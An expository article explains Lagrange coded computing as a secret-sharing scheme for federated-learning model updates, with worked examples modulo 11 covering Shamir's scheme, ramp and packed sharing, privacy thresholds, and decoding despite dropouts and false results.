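# Lagrange coded computing as a secret-sharing scheme for model updates

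## Background: model updates, finite fields and Shamir's secret sharing

Lagrange coded computing (LCC) spreads data over many computers so that small groups of them learn nothing about it, while all of them together can still compute with it. Yu, Li and colleagues designed it in *Lagrange Coded Computing* (2018) for machine-learning calculations too large for one machine. Its encoding step also works on its own as a secret-sharing scheme, which turns a secret into several shares so that enough shares rebuild the secret and too few reveal nothing. The secrets are often model updates, the vectors of numbers that participants send to a server in federated learning. LCC extends a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, and most of it is easy to follow once that scheme is clear.

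### How a model update can expose training data

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since everything a person types would help train a keyboard's word prediction, but few people would want to upload it. According to *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, the method also suits hospitals and biobanks that are not allowed to share patient records.

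A round begins when the server picks a random subset of participants and sends them the current model's parameters, a list of d numbers. Each participant trains the model on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) defines the model update as the difference between the two lists, so it too has d entries. The server combines the updates, typically as an average that gives more weight to participants with more data, uses the result to change the model and starts the next round. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues tested for recognising handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters.

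In the FedSGD variant of federated learning, each participant takes a single training step, so its update is the gradient up to a constant factor. The gradient is a vector that shows how the model's error on the local data changes as each parameter changes. In FedAvg, each participant takes many steps before replying, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

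The raw data never leaves the participant, but the update depends on it and can sometimes reveal it. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that if a model represents text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user has entered.

Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training data from model updates. In the standard form, the attacker guesses an input, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) traces this form back to Zhu and colleagues. For some networks, the attacker can compute the input directly. If every neuron in the first layer receives the whole input x, then for a single training example, the gradient of a neuron's weights is x multiplied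 by some factor c, and the gradient of its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) is c. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x exactly.

With a batch of examples, the division works only at neurons that a single example activates, because the gradient at other neurons mixes several examples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, addressed this by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with only one unrecovered example, and then repeating the attack. Against a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer neurons, a server that only read what it received recovered 99.7% of the photographs in batches of 64 from ImageNet and 94.7% in batches of 128. The rate fell to 17.5% in batches of 256, and on handwritten digits it was below 2% in batches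 of 128. The attack assumes FedSGD, and its extension to FedAvg is future work.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to deployed systems. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that several local training steps by themselves give some protection against guess-and-match attacks. Valadi and colleagues go further, judging that a server which follows the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised vision models, even when the batch is one image. But they tested only guess-and-match attacks, so their result does not contradict the one above, in which the attack exploits a particular kind of first layer.

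Regulators have been cautious. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project went no further. In the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) advises against assuming that the exchanged data are anonymous.

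Much of this argument doesn't apply to secure aggregation, because it reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi point out that an attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, which is why designers usually combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise.

### Colluding participants, dropouts and Byzantine participants

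Secret sharing hides an update from the server by giving shares of it to other participants, who may be curious, unreliable or hostile. Yu and colleagues define a parameter for how many participants of each kind a scheme can tolerate.

The privacy threshold T is the largest number such that any T of the N participants can pool their shares and still learn nothing about the data. Formally, the mutual information between the data and any T shares is zero. This means the T shares follow the same probability distribution whatever the data are, so even unlimited computing power would not help the colluders. In Mehmood and colleagues' threat model, the server may be one of the colluders.

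Participants may also answer after the server has finished decoding, when their results are no longer useful, or not answer at all. S is the number of such dropouts that a scheme tolerates. Dropouts are routine with phones, which according to McMahan and colleagues are typically available only while they are charged, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Machines in data centres can also be late. Yu and colleagues cite measurements in which a small fraction of machines ran five to eight times slower than the average.

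A Byzantine participant may send anything, including false values that it has chosen to do the most damage. The number tolerated is A.

These demands conflict, because a larger T increases the number of shares that must reveal nothing on their own, while a larger S reduces the number the server can rely on.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Secret sharing with perfect privacy needs a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The whole numbers from 0 to 10 form such a field if one replaces every result with its remainder after division by 11. Then 8 + 5 = 2, because 13 leaves remainder 2, and 3 − 7 = 7, because −4 and 7 differ by 11. To divide by 7, one multiplies by its inverse, which is 8 because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves remainder 1. So 5/7 = 5 × 8 = 40 = 7.

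The modulus has to be prime, because otherwise some nonzero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 12, for example, 3 × 4 = 0, so neither 3 nor 4 has an inverse. Real systems first round the entries of an update to whole numbers, then work modulo a prime much larger than 11, commonly above 2³² according to Mehmood and colleagues.

Wrapping around makes perfect hiding possible. For example, a secret between 0 and 10 can be hidden by adding a random number from the same range. In ordinary arithmetic, a total of 20 would reveal that the secret is 10, since only 10 + 10 produces it. Modulo 11, every total from 0 to 10 is equally likely whatever the secret is, so the total carries no information about it.

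### One polynomial through given points

Two points determine a straight line. Three points with different x-values determine a curve of degree at most 2, and in general m such points determine exactly one polynomial of degree below m.

Suppose two polynomials of degree below m pass through the same m points. Their difference also has degree below m and is zero at all m points. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, because each zero r lets one split off a factor (x − r). So the difference is the zero polynomial, and the two polynomials are the same. Block (2026) proves the correctness of Shamir's scheme from this fact in *CS 594*, a university cryptography course. The limit on zeros holds in any field but can fail outside one. For example, modulo 8, the polynomial x² − 1 has degree 2 but four zeros (1, 3, 5 and 7).

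Lagrange interpolation finds the polynomial. For three points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), start with

ℓ₁(x) = (x − x₂)(x − x₃) / ((x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃)).

This expression equals 1 at x₁ and 0 at the other two points. Build ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ in the same way, each equal to 1 at its own point and 0 at the others. Then

q(x) = y₁ℓ₁(x) + y₂ℓ₂(x) + y₃ℓ₃(x)

passes through all three points. With m points, each ℓ has m − 1 factors above the line and m − 1 below. There is no need to work out the coefficients of q. To find its value at one place, it's enough to evaluate the ℓ's there and use them as weights for the known y-values.

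### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses the problem of guarding cryptographic keys. It opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 physical locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir uses a polynomial to enforce the same rule, so each scientist needs only one number.

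To share a secret s among N participants with privacy threshold T, choose a prime p larger than both s and N. Draw T random coefficients a₁, …, a_T, each uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and form

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_T x^T (modulo p).

Participant i receives the share q(i). The secret s is the constant term, q(0), so nobody may receive the value at 0. Because q has degree at most T, any T + 1 shares determine q, and interpolation at x = 0 returns s.

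For example, if p = 11, N = 4, T = 2, the secret is 7 and the random coefficients are 6 and 2, then q(x) = 7 + 6x + 2x², and participants 1 to 4 receive the shares 4, 5, 10 and 8. If participant 3 drops out, the remaining points are 1, 2 and 4. Their Lagrange weights at x = 0 are 8/3, 4/(−2) and 2/6, which are 10, 9 and 4 modulo 11. The weighted sum of the shares is 4 × 10 + 5 × 9 + 8 × 4 = 117, which equals the secret, 7, modulo 11.

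Participants 1 and 2 learn nothing about the secret by comparing their shares, 4 and 5. If the secret were 0, the polynomial 4x² would fit both shares, and if it were 1, 1 + 4x + 10x² would fit. Exactly one polynomial fits for each of the eleven possible secrets, because the supposed secret supplies the third point. Each of these polynomials corresponds to one pair of random coefficients, and all pairs were equally likely, so every secret was equally likely to produce these two shares. Shamir's proof is the same argument for general p and T.

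The argument depends on the dealer drawing the coefficients from the full range, including zero. The straight line 3 + x also passes through the two shares, so if the dealer had required a₂ ≠ 0 to guarantee a parabola, the colluders could have ruled out 3 as the secret.

False shares are harder to deal with. If participant 4 reports 9 instead of 8, the weighted sum becomes 121 and the server rebuilds 0 instead of 7. The server cannot detect the error, because any three values fit some polynomial of degree at most 2. With a correct share from participant 3, it could detect the error but not identify who sent the false share.

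The main difficulty in applying Shamir's scheme to a model update is the update's length. The scheme hides one field element at a time, so a participant has to run it d times, with fresh random coefficients for each entry, and every recipient gets a share of d elements. The shares can usefully be added. If each participant adds up the shares it holds of everyone's updates, the totals are shares of the summed update, from which the server can rebuild only the sum. Shamir listed among the advantages of his scheme that a piece is never larger than the original data. This keeps the shares small for a key of a few hundred bits, but each share of a model update is as long as the update itself.

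With a million entries and N = 100, a participant who shares an update with the 99 others sends 99 million field elements, compared with one million for an unprotected update. At four bytes per element, that is about 400 megabytes. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, so each participant would need more than six minutes per round to send the shares, even though the model is small by current standards. Cutting the update into blocks and sharing each block separately, as Shamir advised for long secrets, keeps the numbers small but does not reduce the total traffic. LCC encodes K blocks in the same polynomial, which shortens each share to d/K elements but raises the number of shares needed for rebuilding from T + 1 to K + T.

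## How one polynomial shares a whole vector

The polynomial in Shamir's scheme encodes one secret number, its value at 0. A polynomial of higher degree can take prescribed values at several points, so it can encode several secrets. LCC uses a polynomial whose values are the K blocks of an update at K points and random blocks at T further points. Each participant then receives the polynomial's value at its own point.

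### From a vector to N shares

Yu and colleagues describe the encoding for a dataset, but it works in the same way for an update of d field elements:

1. Cut the update into K blocks X₁, …, X_K of d/K elements each. If K does not divide d, lengthen the update first. Mehmood and colleagues pad it with random elements.
2. Draw T random blocks Z₁, …, Z_T of the same length, with every element uniform between 0 and p − 1.
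3. Choose K + T different field elements β₁, …, β_{K+T} as the points for the blocks, and N different field elements α₁, …, α_N as the participants' points. No α may equal any of β₁, …, β_K.
4. Form the polynomial u of degree at most K + T − 1 that equals X₁, …, X_K at the first K of the β's and Z₁, …, Z_T at the other T.
5. Send participant i the share u(α_i).

Lagrange interpolation gives the polynomial directly:

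u(z) = X₁ℓ₁(z) + … + X_Kℓ_K(z) + Z₁ℓ_{K+1}(z) + … + Z_Tℓ_{K+T}(z).

Here ℓ_i(z) is the product of the fractions (z − β_k)/(β_i − β_k), one for each k other than i. Because the blocks are vectors, u(z) is also a vector, with d/K elements. In effect, u is d/K separate polynomials, one for each position in a block, all using the same ℓ_i. Any K + T shares determine u, and its values at β₁, …, β_K are the blocks.

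The restriction in step 3 is needed because u(β₁) = X₁, so a participant assigned the point β₁ would receive a whole block of the update unmasked. A participant may be assigned a point that carries a random block, since its share is then pure noise. The field therefore needs at least N + K elements, which is hardly a constraint when p exceeds 2³².

If T = 0, there is no privacy to protect and the restriction no longer applies. In their linear regression experiments, Yu and colleagues placed four blocks at the points 1 to 4 and forty machines at the points 0 to 39, so four of the machines each stored one block unencoded.

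The α's and β's are public constants that everyone can reuse in every round. *Security of Ramp Schemes* (Blakley and Meadows, 1985) made this point about a wider family of schemes. Publishing the constants reveals nothing about the secret, reusing them saves the dealer from choosing new ones each time, and each participant needs to keep secret only the value it receives.

*Ramp Secret Sharing*, a course text from TU Berlin's CommIT group, considers a gradient with a million entries and 100 users, where 30 colluders must learn nothing and any 70 users must be able to rebuild the gradient. Here T = 30 and K = 40, so each share has 25,000 elements instead of the million needed with Shamir's scheme. At 1 megabyte per second, a user can upload the shares for the other 99 users in about ten seconds, instead of more than six minutes. The server can still rebuild the gradient if 30 users drop out.

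Calculating the 100 shares directly also takes fewer multiplications, at 175 million compared with 3 billion for a million separate runs of Shamir's scheme with the same T. For large N, Yu and colleagues point to fast interpolation algorithms whose running time grows almost in proportion to the total size of the shares.

Together, the shares are N/K times as long as the update, so a designer wants K as large as possible. But the server needs K + T shares, and S participants may drop out, so K cannot exceed N − T − S.

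No other scheme with the same two thresholds can have shorter shares on average. In any group of K + T participants, the shares of any T members carry no information about the update, but all K + T shares together determine it. The other K shares must therefore contain at least as much information as the whole update, which has d elements, so they must average at least d/K elements each.

LCC also uses only T random blocks, and Yu and colleagues show that any linear scheme reaching the same limits on dropouts, false results and collusion needs at least that many. They took the proof almost verbatim from a thesis by Huang on distributed storage.

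### An example modulo 11

Let p = 11, K = 2 and T = 1, and let the update consist of two numbers, 4 and 7, so that each block is a single number. Put 4 at z = 1, 7 at z = 2 and a random number, say 5, at z = 3. The three ℓ's are

ℓ₁(z) = (z − 2)(z − 3)/2,

ℓ₂(z) = −(z − 1)(z − 3),

ℓ₃(z) = (z − 1)(z − 2)/2.

In ordinary arithmetic, 4ℓ₁ + 7ℓ₂ + 5ℓ₃ is −(5/2)z² + (21/2)z − 4. Modulo 11, where 1/2 is 6, this becomes

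u(z) = 3z² + 5z + 7.

Each of five participants gets one of the points 4 to 8. The table lists the values of the ℓ's at these points, modulo 11, and the resulting shares.

| | z = 4 | z = 5 | z = 6 | z = 7 | z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁, multiplies X₁ = 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| ℓ₂, multiplies X₂ = 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ℓ₃, multiplies Z = 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Share u(z) | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

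For instance, the share at z = 4 is 4 × 1 + 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 75, which leaves remainder 9. Some shares are equal by coincidence.

If the participants at 6 and 8 drop out, the server holds the shares 9, 8 and 2 from the points 4, 5 and 7. The Lagrange weights of these points at z = 1 are 8, −9 and 2, so the first block is 8 × 9 − 9 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 4. At z = 2 the weights are 5, −5 and 1, so the second block is 5 × 9 − 5 × 8 + 2 = 7. The weights depend only on which participants answered, so for an update with a million entries, the server calculates them once and applies them at every position.

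The dealer needs a fresh random number Z for every position in the vector. If it used the same Z at two positions, the participant at 4 could subtract one element of its share from the other to cancel Z and learn how X₁ − 3X₂ changes between the two positions.

### Why T shares reveal nothing

The first three rows of numbers in the table form the encoding matrix, which Yu and colleagues call U. In general, U has K + T rows, one per block, and N columns, one per participant. The entry in row i and column j is ℓ_i(α_j). A participant's share is the sum of the blocks, each multiplied by its entry in that participant's column.

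Suppose T participants collude. Keep only their T columns, and split these into the top K rows, U_top, and the bottom T rows, U_bottom. With X = (X₁, …, X_K) and Z = (Z₁, …, Z_T), the colluders' shares are

X·U_top + Z·U_bottom.

Only the first term, X·U_top, depends on the update. U_bottom is a T×T matrix. If it has an inverse, every possible value of Z·U_bottom comes from exactly one Z. Since all choices of Z are equally likely, so are all values of Z·U_bottom. Adding X·U_top shifts these values but leaves them equally likely. The shares held by T colluders are therefore uniformly distributed whatever the update is, so they reveal nothing about it, and neither do the shares held by fewer than T colluders.

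It remains to show that U_bottom always has an inverse. If it had none, some Z that is not all zeros would give Z·U_bottom = 0. The polynomial that is 0 at the K data points β₁, …, β_K and takes the values Z at the random points has degree at most K + T − 1, and it is not the zero polynomial because some entry of Z is not 0. But because Z·U_bottom = 0, it is also 0 at the colluders' T points. It would then have K + T different zeros, more than its degree allows, so no such Z exists.

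This argument depends on the restriction on the α's. If a colluder's point were one of β₁, …, β_K, the two groups of zeros would overlap, leaving too few distinct zeros for a contradiction.

Yu and colleagues prove the same lemma by factoring a nonzero number out of each row and each column of U_bottom. This leaves the matrix for interpolating a polynomial through the T random points alone, which has an inverse. The factor from participant j's column is (α_j − β₁)⋯(α_j − β_K), which is nonzero only because α_j is not one of the data points β₁, …, β_K.

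In the example, U_bottom is a single number from the third row of the table: 3, 6, 10, 4 or 10. None is 0, so each participant's share contains a nonzero multiple of Z, which hides everything else.

### What more than T shares reveal

In LCC, the privacy threshold T and the reconstruction threshold K + T differ by K shares, compared with one share in Shamir's scheme. A group with more than T but fewer than K + T shares learns something about the vector.

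Suppose the participants at 4 and 5 compare their shares. Before reduction modulo 11, the ℓ's at these points give

X₁ − 3X₂ + 3Z = 9,

3X₁ − 8X₂ + 6Z = 8.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second removes Z and leaves

−X₁ + 2X₂ = 10.

Of the 121 possible pairs of blocks, 11 satisfy this equation, including (1, 0), (3, 1) and the true pair (4, 7). For each of the 11, exactly one value of Z produces the observed shares. Since all values of Z were equally likely, the shares give the colluders no reason to prefer one of these pairs to another. The colluders have learned only this equation, but a third share would give them a second one and determine both blocks.

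In general, T + j shares give T + j equations at each position in the blocks. The colluders need T of them to eliminate the random numbers, which leaves j independent equations in the K data values. So T + j shares reveal exactly j linear combinations of the blocks, and p^(K−j) of the p^K possibilities remain at each position.

In Blakley and Meadows's formula, written in the notation used here, someone who holds m shares faces min{K, max{0, K + T − m}} degrees of uncertainty. Plotted against m, the uncertainty stays at K up to m = T, then falls by one with each additional share until it reaches 0 at m = K + T. Blakley and Meadows named ramp schemes after the sloping part of this graph.

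With LCC's encoding, each share beyond T reveals a combination of all the blocks, and no single block can be determined from fewer than K + T shares. Given K + T − 1 shares, X₁ could still have any value, because the shares and a chosen X₁ prescribe u at K + T different points, and a polynomial of degree at most K + T − 1 can take any values at that many points. The TU Berlin text instead says that each share beyond T reveals one more "chunk" of the secret.

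This property depends on the blocks being values of the polynomial at chosen points. The TU Berlin text describes a construction it calls simpler and equivalent, in which the blocks are K of the polynomial's coefficients and the other T coefficients are random. With K = 2 and T = 1, the polynomial could be X₁ + X₂z + Zz². A single share still reveals nothing. But modulo 11, the squares of 4 and 7 are both 5, so the participants at 4 and 7 can subtract their shares to cancel X₁ and Z, which leaves a known multiple of X₂. Blakley and Meadows warned about this kind of leak and proposed choosing the constants so that the conditions defining the secret's entries and the shares are independent of one another. LCC meets this condition automatically because its α's differ from the β's that carry data.

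A group between the two thresholds can still learn far more than it could from the equations alone, because the entries of a real secret are not uniformly random. Blakley and Meadows considered eight letters stored as 64 bits, with K = 2, T = 3 and an opponent who holds four shares. If the dealer shares the letters one at a time, cutting each into two blocks of four bits, the four shares leave 16 candidates for each letter. But only 26 of the 256 possible bytes are letters, so only one or two of the 16 candidates are letters, and the opponent can read the message without a computer.

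Blakley and Meadows recommended cutting the whole message into two blocks of 32 bits instead, which leaves more than 4 billion candidates. That is weak protection today, because there are 26⁸ strings of eight letters, about 209 billion, and one equation over a field of 2³² elements reduces them to about 49. A computer can find the remaining strings by trying the 456,976 possible values of the first four letters.

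Model updates have the same weakness, because their entries are small numbers in a large field. Suppose the dealer rounds each entry to a whole number from 0 to 4,095 and uses a prime just above 2³², with K = 2, T = 1 and the blocks at the same points as in the example. If the participants at the points 90 and 95 collude, eliminating Z gives them the value of

4183X₂ − 4092X₁.

The two products stay below 18 million, so nothing wraps around. Because 4183 and 4092 have no common factor, two different pairs can give the same value only if their X₁'s differ by at least 4183, which is more than the range allows. The two colluders therefore learn both entries exactly at every position, which gives them the whole update even though the reconstruction threshold is three.

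According to the TU Berlin text, T + j shares leak j/K of the information in the secret, which would be half in this case. That figure is right for uniformly random blocks. For other secrets, T + j shares reveal at most j·log₂ p bits per position, which can be all the information in the secret. The same text warns that ramp schemes are commonly mistaken for being perfectly secret against every group too small to rebuild the secret. For model updates, a designer should rely only on T for secrecy and make it at least as large as the biggest plausible coalition.

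### Ramp schemes and packed sharing

When K = 1, LCC is Shamir's scheme. If the single block is the polynomial's value at 0, the only difference is that Shamir's scheme draws random coefficients, while LCC draws random values at T other points. Each set of coefficients corresponds to exactly one set of values, so both methods pick uniformly from the same polynomials.

Placing several secrets on one polynomial goes back to 1981. In *On Sharing Secrets and Reed-Solomon Codes*, McEliece and Sarwate connected Shamir's scheme with Reed–Solomon codes, which protect data against errors by storing extra values of a polynomial. In their version for long secrets, as quoted in the documentation of the software library *secret-sharing-rs*, the K parts of the secret fill the first K positions of a codeword, and Lagrange interpolation fills the rest. The participants receive only values from the later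 positions.

Without the random blocks, LCC's polynomial produces shares of the same length, and K shares suffice to rebuild the secret. But T is 0, so even one share reveals a combination of the secret's parts. An opponent with K − 1 shares can narrow the secret from p^K candidates to p.

Karnin, Greene and Hellman, in *On Secret Sharing Systems* (1983), described a general linear scheme that includes Shamir's and extends to several secrets. Blakley and Meadows then treated the whole range between Shamir's scheme and one with no random part, aiming to reduce storage. They imagined a magazine that wants to store a mailing list of 12 rolls of magnetic tape in six boxes, so that any four boxes restore it. A threshold scheme such as Shamir's needs 72 rolls, while a ramp scheme with K = 3 and T = 1 needs 24. A competitor who stole three boxes would learn something about the list, but they thought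 it would probably be too little to be useful.

Their paper is mostly about hyperplanes in general position, but it also explains in one sentence how to turn Shamir's scheme into a ramp scheme by making the secret the list of the polynomial's values at several chosen points. Under their general rule, the dealer picks at random among all the polynomials that fit the secret. LCC's encoding does the same, because each choice of Z₁, …, Z_T gives a different polynomial through the K data blocks, and every such polynomial comes from some choice. If the participants' points avoid the data points, the two schemes produce the same shares with the same probabilities.

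Cryptographers usually call this construction packed secret sharing and credit it to Franklin and Yung (1992), in *Communication complexity of secure computation*. The notes *Packed Shamir Secret Sharing* write the polynomial differently from Yu and colleagues. In the notation used here, it is

u(z) = q(z)·(z − β₁)⋯(z − β_K) + X₁L₁(z) + … + X_KL_K(z),

where L₁, …, L_K are the Lagrange polynomials for the K data points alone and q is a random polynomial with T coefficients. The first term is 0 at every data point, so q hides the blocks elsewhere without disturbing them.

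In the example, L₁(z) = 2 − z and L₂(z) = z − 1, and q is a single random number r. The polynomial is r(z − 1)(z − 2) + 3z + 1. Setting r = 3 gives 3z² − 6z + 7, which modulo 11 is the earlier 3z² + 5z + 7. Every value of Z corresponds to one value of r, so here too the two recipes differ only in how they describe the random part.

Franklin and Yung wanted to carry out many secure calculations in parallel with the resources needed for one, and accepted a lower tolerance for collusion in return. *Unconditional Communication-Efficient MPC via Hall's Marriage Theorem* (2022) describes a later protocol by Genkin and colleagues that makes the same trade-off. It packs K secrets into each sharing and tolerates (N − 1)/2 − K + 1 corrupted participants, so each additional secret lowers the tolerance by one. LCC's recovery threshold gives the same limit for a polynomial of degree 2 when nobody drops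 out or sends false results. Packed sharing is still used in other settings too. For instance, *Sharing Transformation and Dishonest Majority MPC with Packed Secret Sharing* (Goyal, Polychroniadou and Song, 2022) uses it for computations in which most participants may be corrupt.

As a way of sharing a vector, LCC adds nothing to the ramp scheme of 1985. Yu and colleagues cite Shamir's paper but none of the work on ramp or packed schemes discussed here. The closest work they cite is Huang's thesis, which is the source of their proof about randomness. Its subject, "secure RAID", is a ramp scheme under another name, in which K symbols are stored on N servers, any N − S servers can restore them, and any T servers learn nothing about them.

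Yu and colleagues do not present the encoding by itself as a breakthrough, however. They note that if the participants merely return their shares, the problem reduces to distributed storage, for which their main result was already well known. One of them, Netanel Raviv, later wrote *Private Polynomial Computation from Lagrange Encoding* (2018) with David Karpuk. The two describe Lagrange encoding as a technique for encoding Reed–Solomon codes and credit Shamir's scheme for the ideas that hide the data.

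Yu and colleagues' contribution is to let participants compute directly on their shares. Each participant applies a polynomial f to its share as if it were ordinary data, and the server decodes f(X₁), …, f(X_K) from a single round of answers. The same shares work for every f up to a certain degree, so the dealer does not need to know in advance which f the participants will compute. Yu and colleagues also worked out how many dropouts, false results and colluders the scheme can tolerate at once, and proved that, under certain conditions, no scheme with linear encoding does better.

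Work on model updates still treats LCC and packed sharing as separate methods. Mehmood and colleagues share updates with LCC in their protocol DISAGG, and note that OPA, the protocol they compare it with, uses packed sharing for its secret keys. They judge that the two methods have similar security guarantees and running times in theory, and leave a detailed comparison to future work. When K, T and the points agree, both methods produce shares with the same length and distribution, so they could differ only in speed and implementation.

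## Computing on shares and decoding despite dropouts and false results

The server usually needs more results to decode f(X₁), …, f(X_K) than the K + T shares that would rebuild the blocks, and still more if some participants drop out or send false results.

### Applying a polynomial to the shares

Participant i holds u(α_i) and computes f(u(α_i)), which is the value of the polynomial f(u(z)) at z = α_i. Since u(β_j) = X_j for each block j, this polynomial equals f(X_j) at β_j. Once the server has enough values to determine f(u(z)), it can evaluate the polynomial at β₁, …, β_K to get f(X₁), …, f(X_K).

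The number of values it needs depends on the degree. For an f with several variables, deg f means the total degree, which is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, so x₁x₂ and x₁² both have degree 2. Each entry of u(z) has degree at most K + T − 1, so a product of deg f entries has degree at most (K + T − 1)·deg f. Determining a polynomial takes one more value than its degree, which gives the recovery threshold, the number of correct results that the server needs:

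(K + T − 1)·deg f + 1.

For a function of degree 1, the server needs K + T results, the same as the reconstruction threshold. Participants can therefore add shares of different updates, or multiply them by public constants, without raising the number of results needed. Multiplying shares by each other does raise it. In the earlier example with 100 users, K = 40 and T = 30, squaring the entries of the gradient would take 139 results. With the same T and no dropouts, 100 users can compute squares only if K is at most 20, which at least doubles the length of each share.

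Raviv and Karpuk prove a general version of this. If two lists contain the values of two polynomials at the same N points, multiplying the lists entry by entry gives the values of the product polynomial, whose degree is the sum of the two degrees.

Every encoded input counts towards the degree of the computation. In *CodedPrivateML* (2019), participants compute parts of a gradient for logistic regression from encoded training data and an encoded model. The formula multiplies the data matrix by a polynomial of degree r in the product of data and model. The polynomial's highest-degree term contains r factors of that product, each of degree 2, and the data matrix adds 1. The total degree is therefore 2r + 1, which gives a recovery threshold of (2r + 1)(K + T − 1) + 1.

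In the example modulo 11, the blocks are 4 and 7, u(z) = 3z² + 5z + 7, and the participants at the points 4 to 8 hold the shares 9, 8, 2, 2 and 8. If they square their shares, they get 4, 9, 4, 4 and 9. The recovery threshold is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the server needs all five results. The Lagrange weights of the five points at z = 1 are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 4, and

2 × 4 + 5 × 9 + 5 × 4 + 7 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 137,

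which is 5 modulo 11. This is correct, because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5. At z = 2 the weights are 4, 4, 1, 9 and 5, and the sum again happens to be 137. That is correct too, since 7² = 49 also leaves remainder 5. A practical system would use a prime large enough for the server to get 16 and 49.

The server needs more than three squared shares to find the squared blocks, although three shares were enough to rebuild the blocks themselves. If it applied the weights that earlier recovered the first block to the results from the points 4, 5 and 7, it would get 8 × 4 − 9 × 9 + 2 × 4 = −41, which is 3 modulo 11 instead of 5.

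Decoding also reveals the whole polynomial u(z)² to the server, not just the two squares. The squares alone would leave four possible pairs of blocks, since 4 and 7 both have the square 5. The polynomial leaves only two, (4, 7) and (7, 4), because only u(z) and −u(z) have the square u(z)². This is harmless in Yu and colleagues' setting because the server supplied the data. If the data belongs to the participants, they need to re-randomise the results before decoding, by replacing them with fresh random shares of the same values.

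### Correcting false results

The results that participants return form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, so the server can use extra results to tolerate missing and false ones. Let D = (K + T − 1)·deg f be the largest possible degree of f(u(z)). If all the returned results are correct, any D + 1 of them determine the polynomial, so tolerating each dropout requires one extra participant.

The server needs two extra results for each false one it must tolerate. Suppose it receives n results, of which at most A are false. The true polynomial then matches at least n − A of them. If a second polynomial of degree at most D also matched at least n − A results, the two polynomials would agree at n − 2A points or more. Different polynomials of degree at most D cannot agree at more than D points, so if n is at least D + 2A + 1, only the true polynomial matches n − A or more results.

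As in Shamir's scheme, one extra result lets the server detect a false result but not identify which one is false, because the remaining results fit some polynomial of degree at most D whichever one the server leaves out.

With S dropouts, the server receives N − S results. LCC therefore works whenever

(K + T − 1)·deg f + S + 2A + 1 ≤ N.

For a fixed number of blocks, the scheme needs one more participant for each additional dropout it tolerates, two more for each additional participant who returns false results, and deg f more for each additional colluder. If participants kept unencoded copies of the K blocks instead, tolerating one more dropout would take K more participants, because the missing participant might hold any of the blocks.

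Yu and colleagues illustrate the condition with squaring, K = 2 and T = S = A = 1. The left side is 2 × 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8, so they use eight participants. Their encoding polynomial has the same form as in the example modulo 11, with the blocks at 1 and 2 and the random block at 3, but their blocks are matrices. Adding three participants at the points 9, 10 and 0 extends that example to their case.

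| Participant's point | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Correct square | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Result the server receives | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | none |
| Checking weight | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | none |

The participant at 0 has dropped out and the one at 6 has sent 7 instead of 4. The server could look for the false result by trying every set of six results, but Yu and colleagues describe a faster method that needs only 2A weighted sums of the results. The weight of each point is 1 divided by the product of its differences from the other points. The table gives these weights multiplied by a common factor, which makes no difference here.

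The method works because the weighted sum is proportional to the coefficient of z⁶ in the polynomial through all seven results. Correct results come from a polynomial of degree 4, so their weighted sum is 0. If the server first multiplies each result by its participant's point, the correct results become values of z·f(u(z)), which has degree 5, so this second weighted sum is also 0. If one participant sends a false result, the first sum becomes a nonzero amount and the second becomes that amount times the participant's point. Dividing the second sum by the first gives that point.

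Here the first sum is 144, or 1 modulo 11, and the second is 963, or 6 modulo 11. The quotient is 6, so the server discards the result from the participant at 6 and decodes from any five of the remaining six. When results are long vectors, once the server finds a false entry from a participant, it can ignore that participant's later entries.

Other methods need fewer extra participants to tolerate each false result. In *Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing* (2021), the server checks each result separately before decoding. A rejected result then counts as a dropout, so the condition contains A instead of 2A. With this change, eight participants in the example above could include two liars as well as one dropout. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) caution in *Generalized Lagrange Coded Computing* that in a small field, such checks lead to wrong decoding with non-negligible probability.

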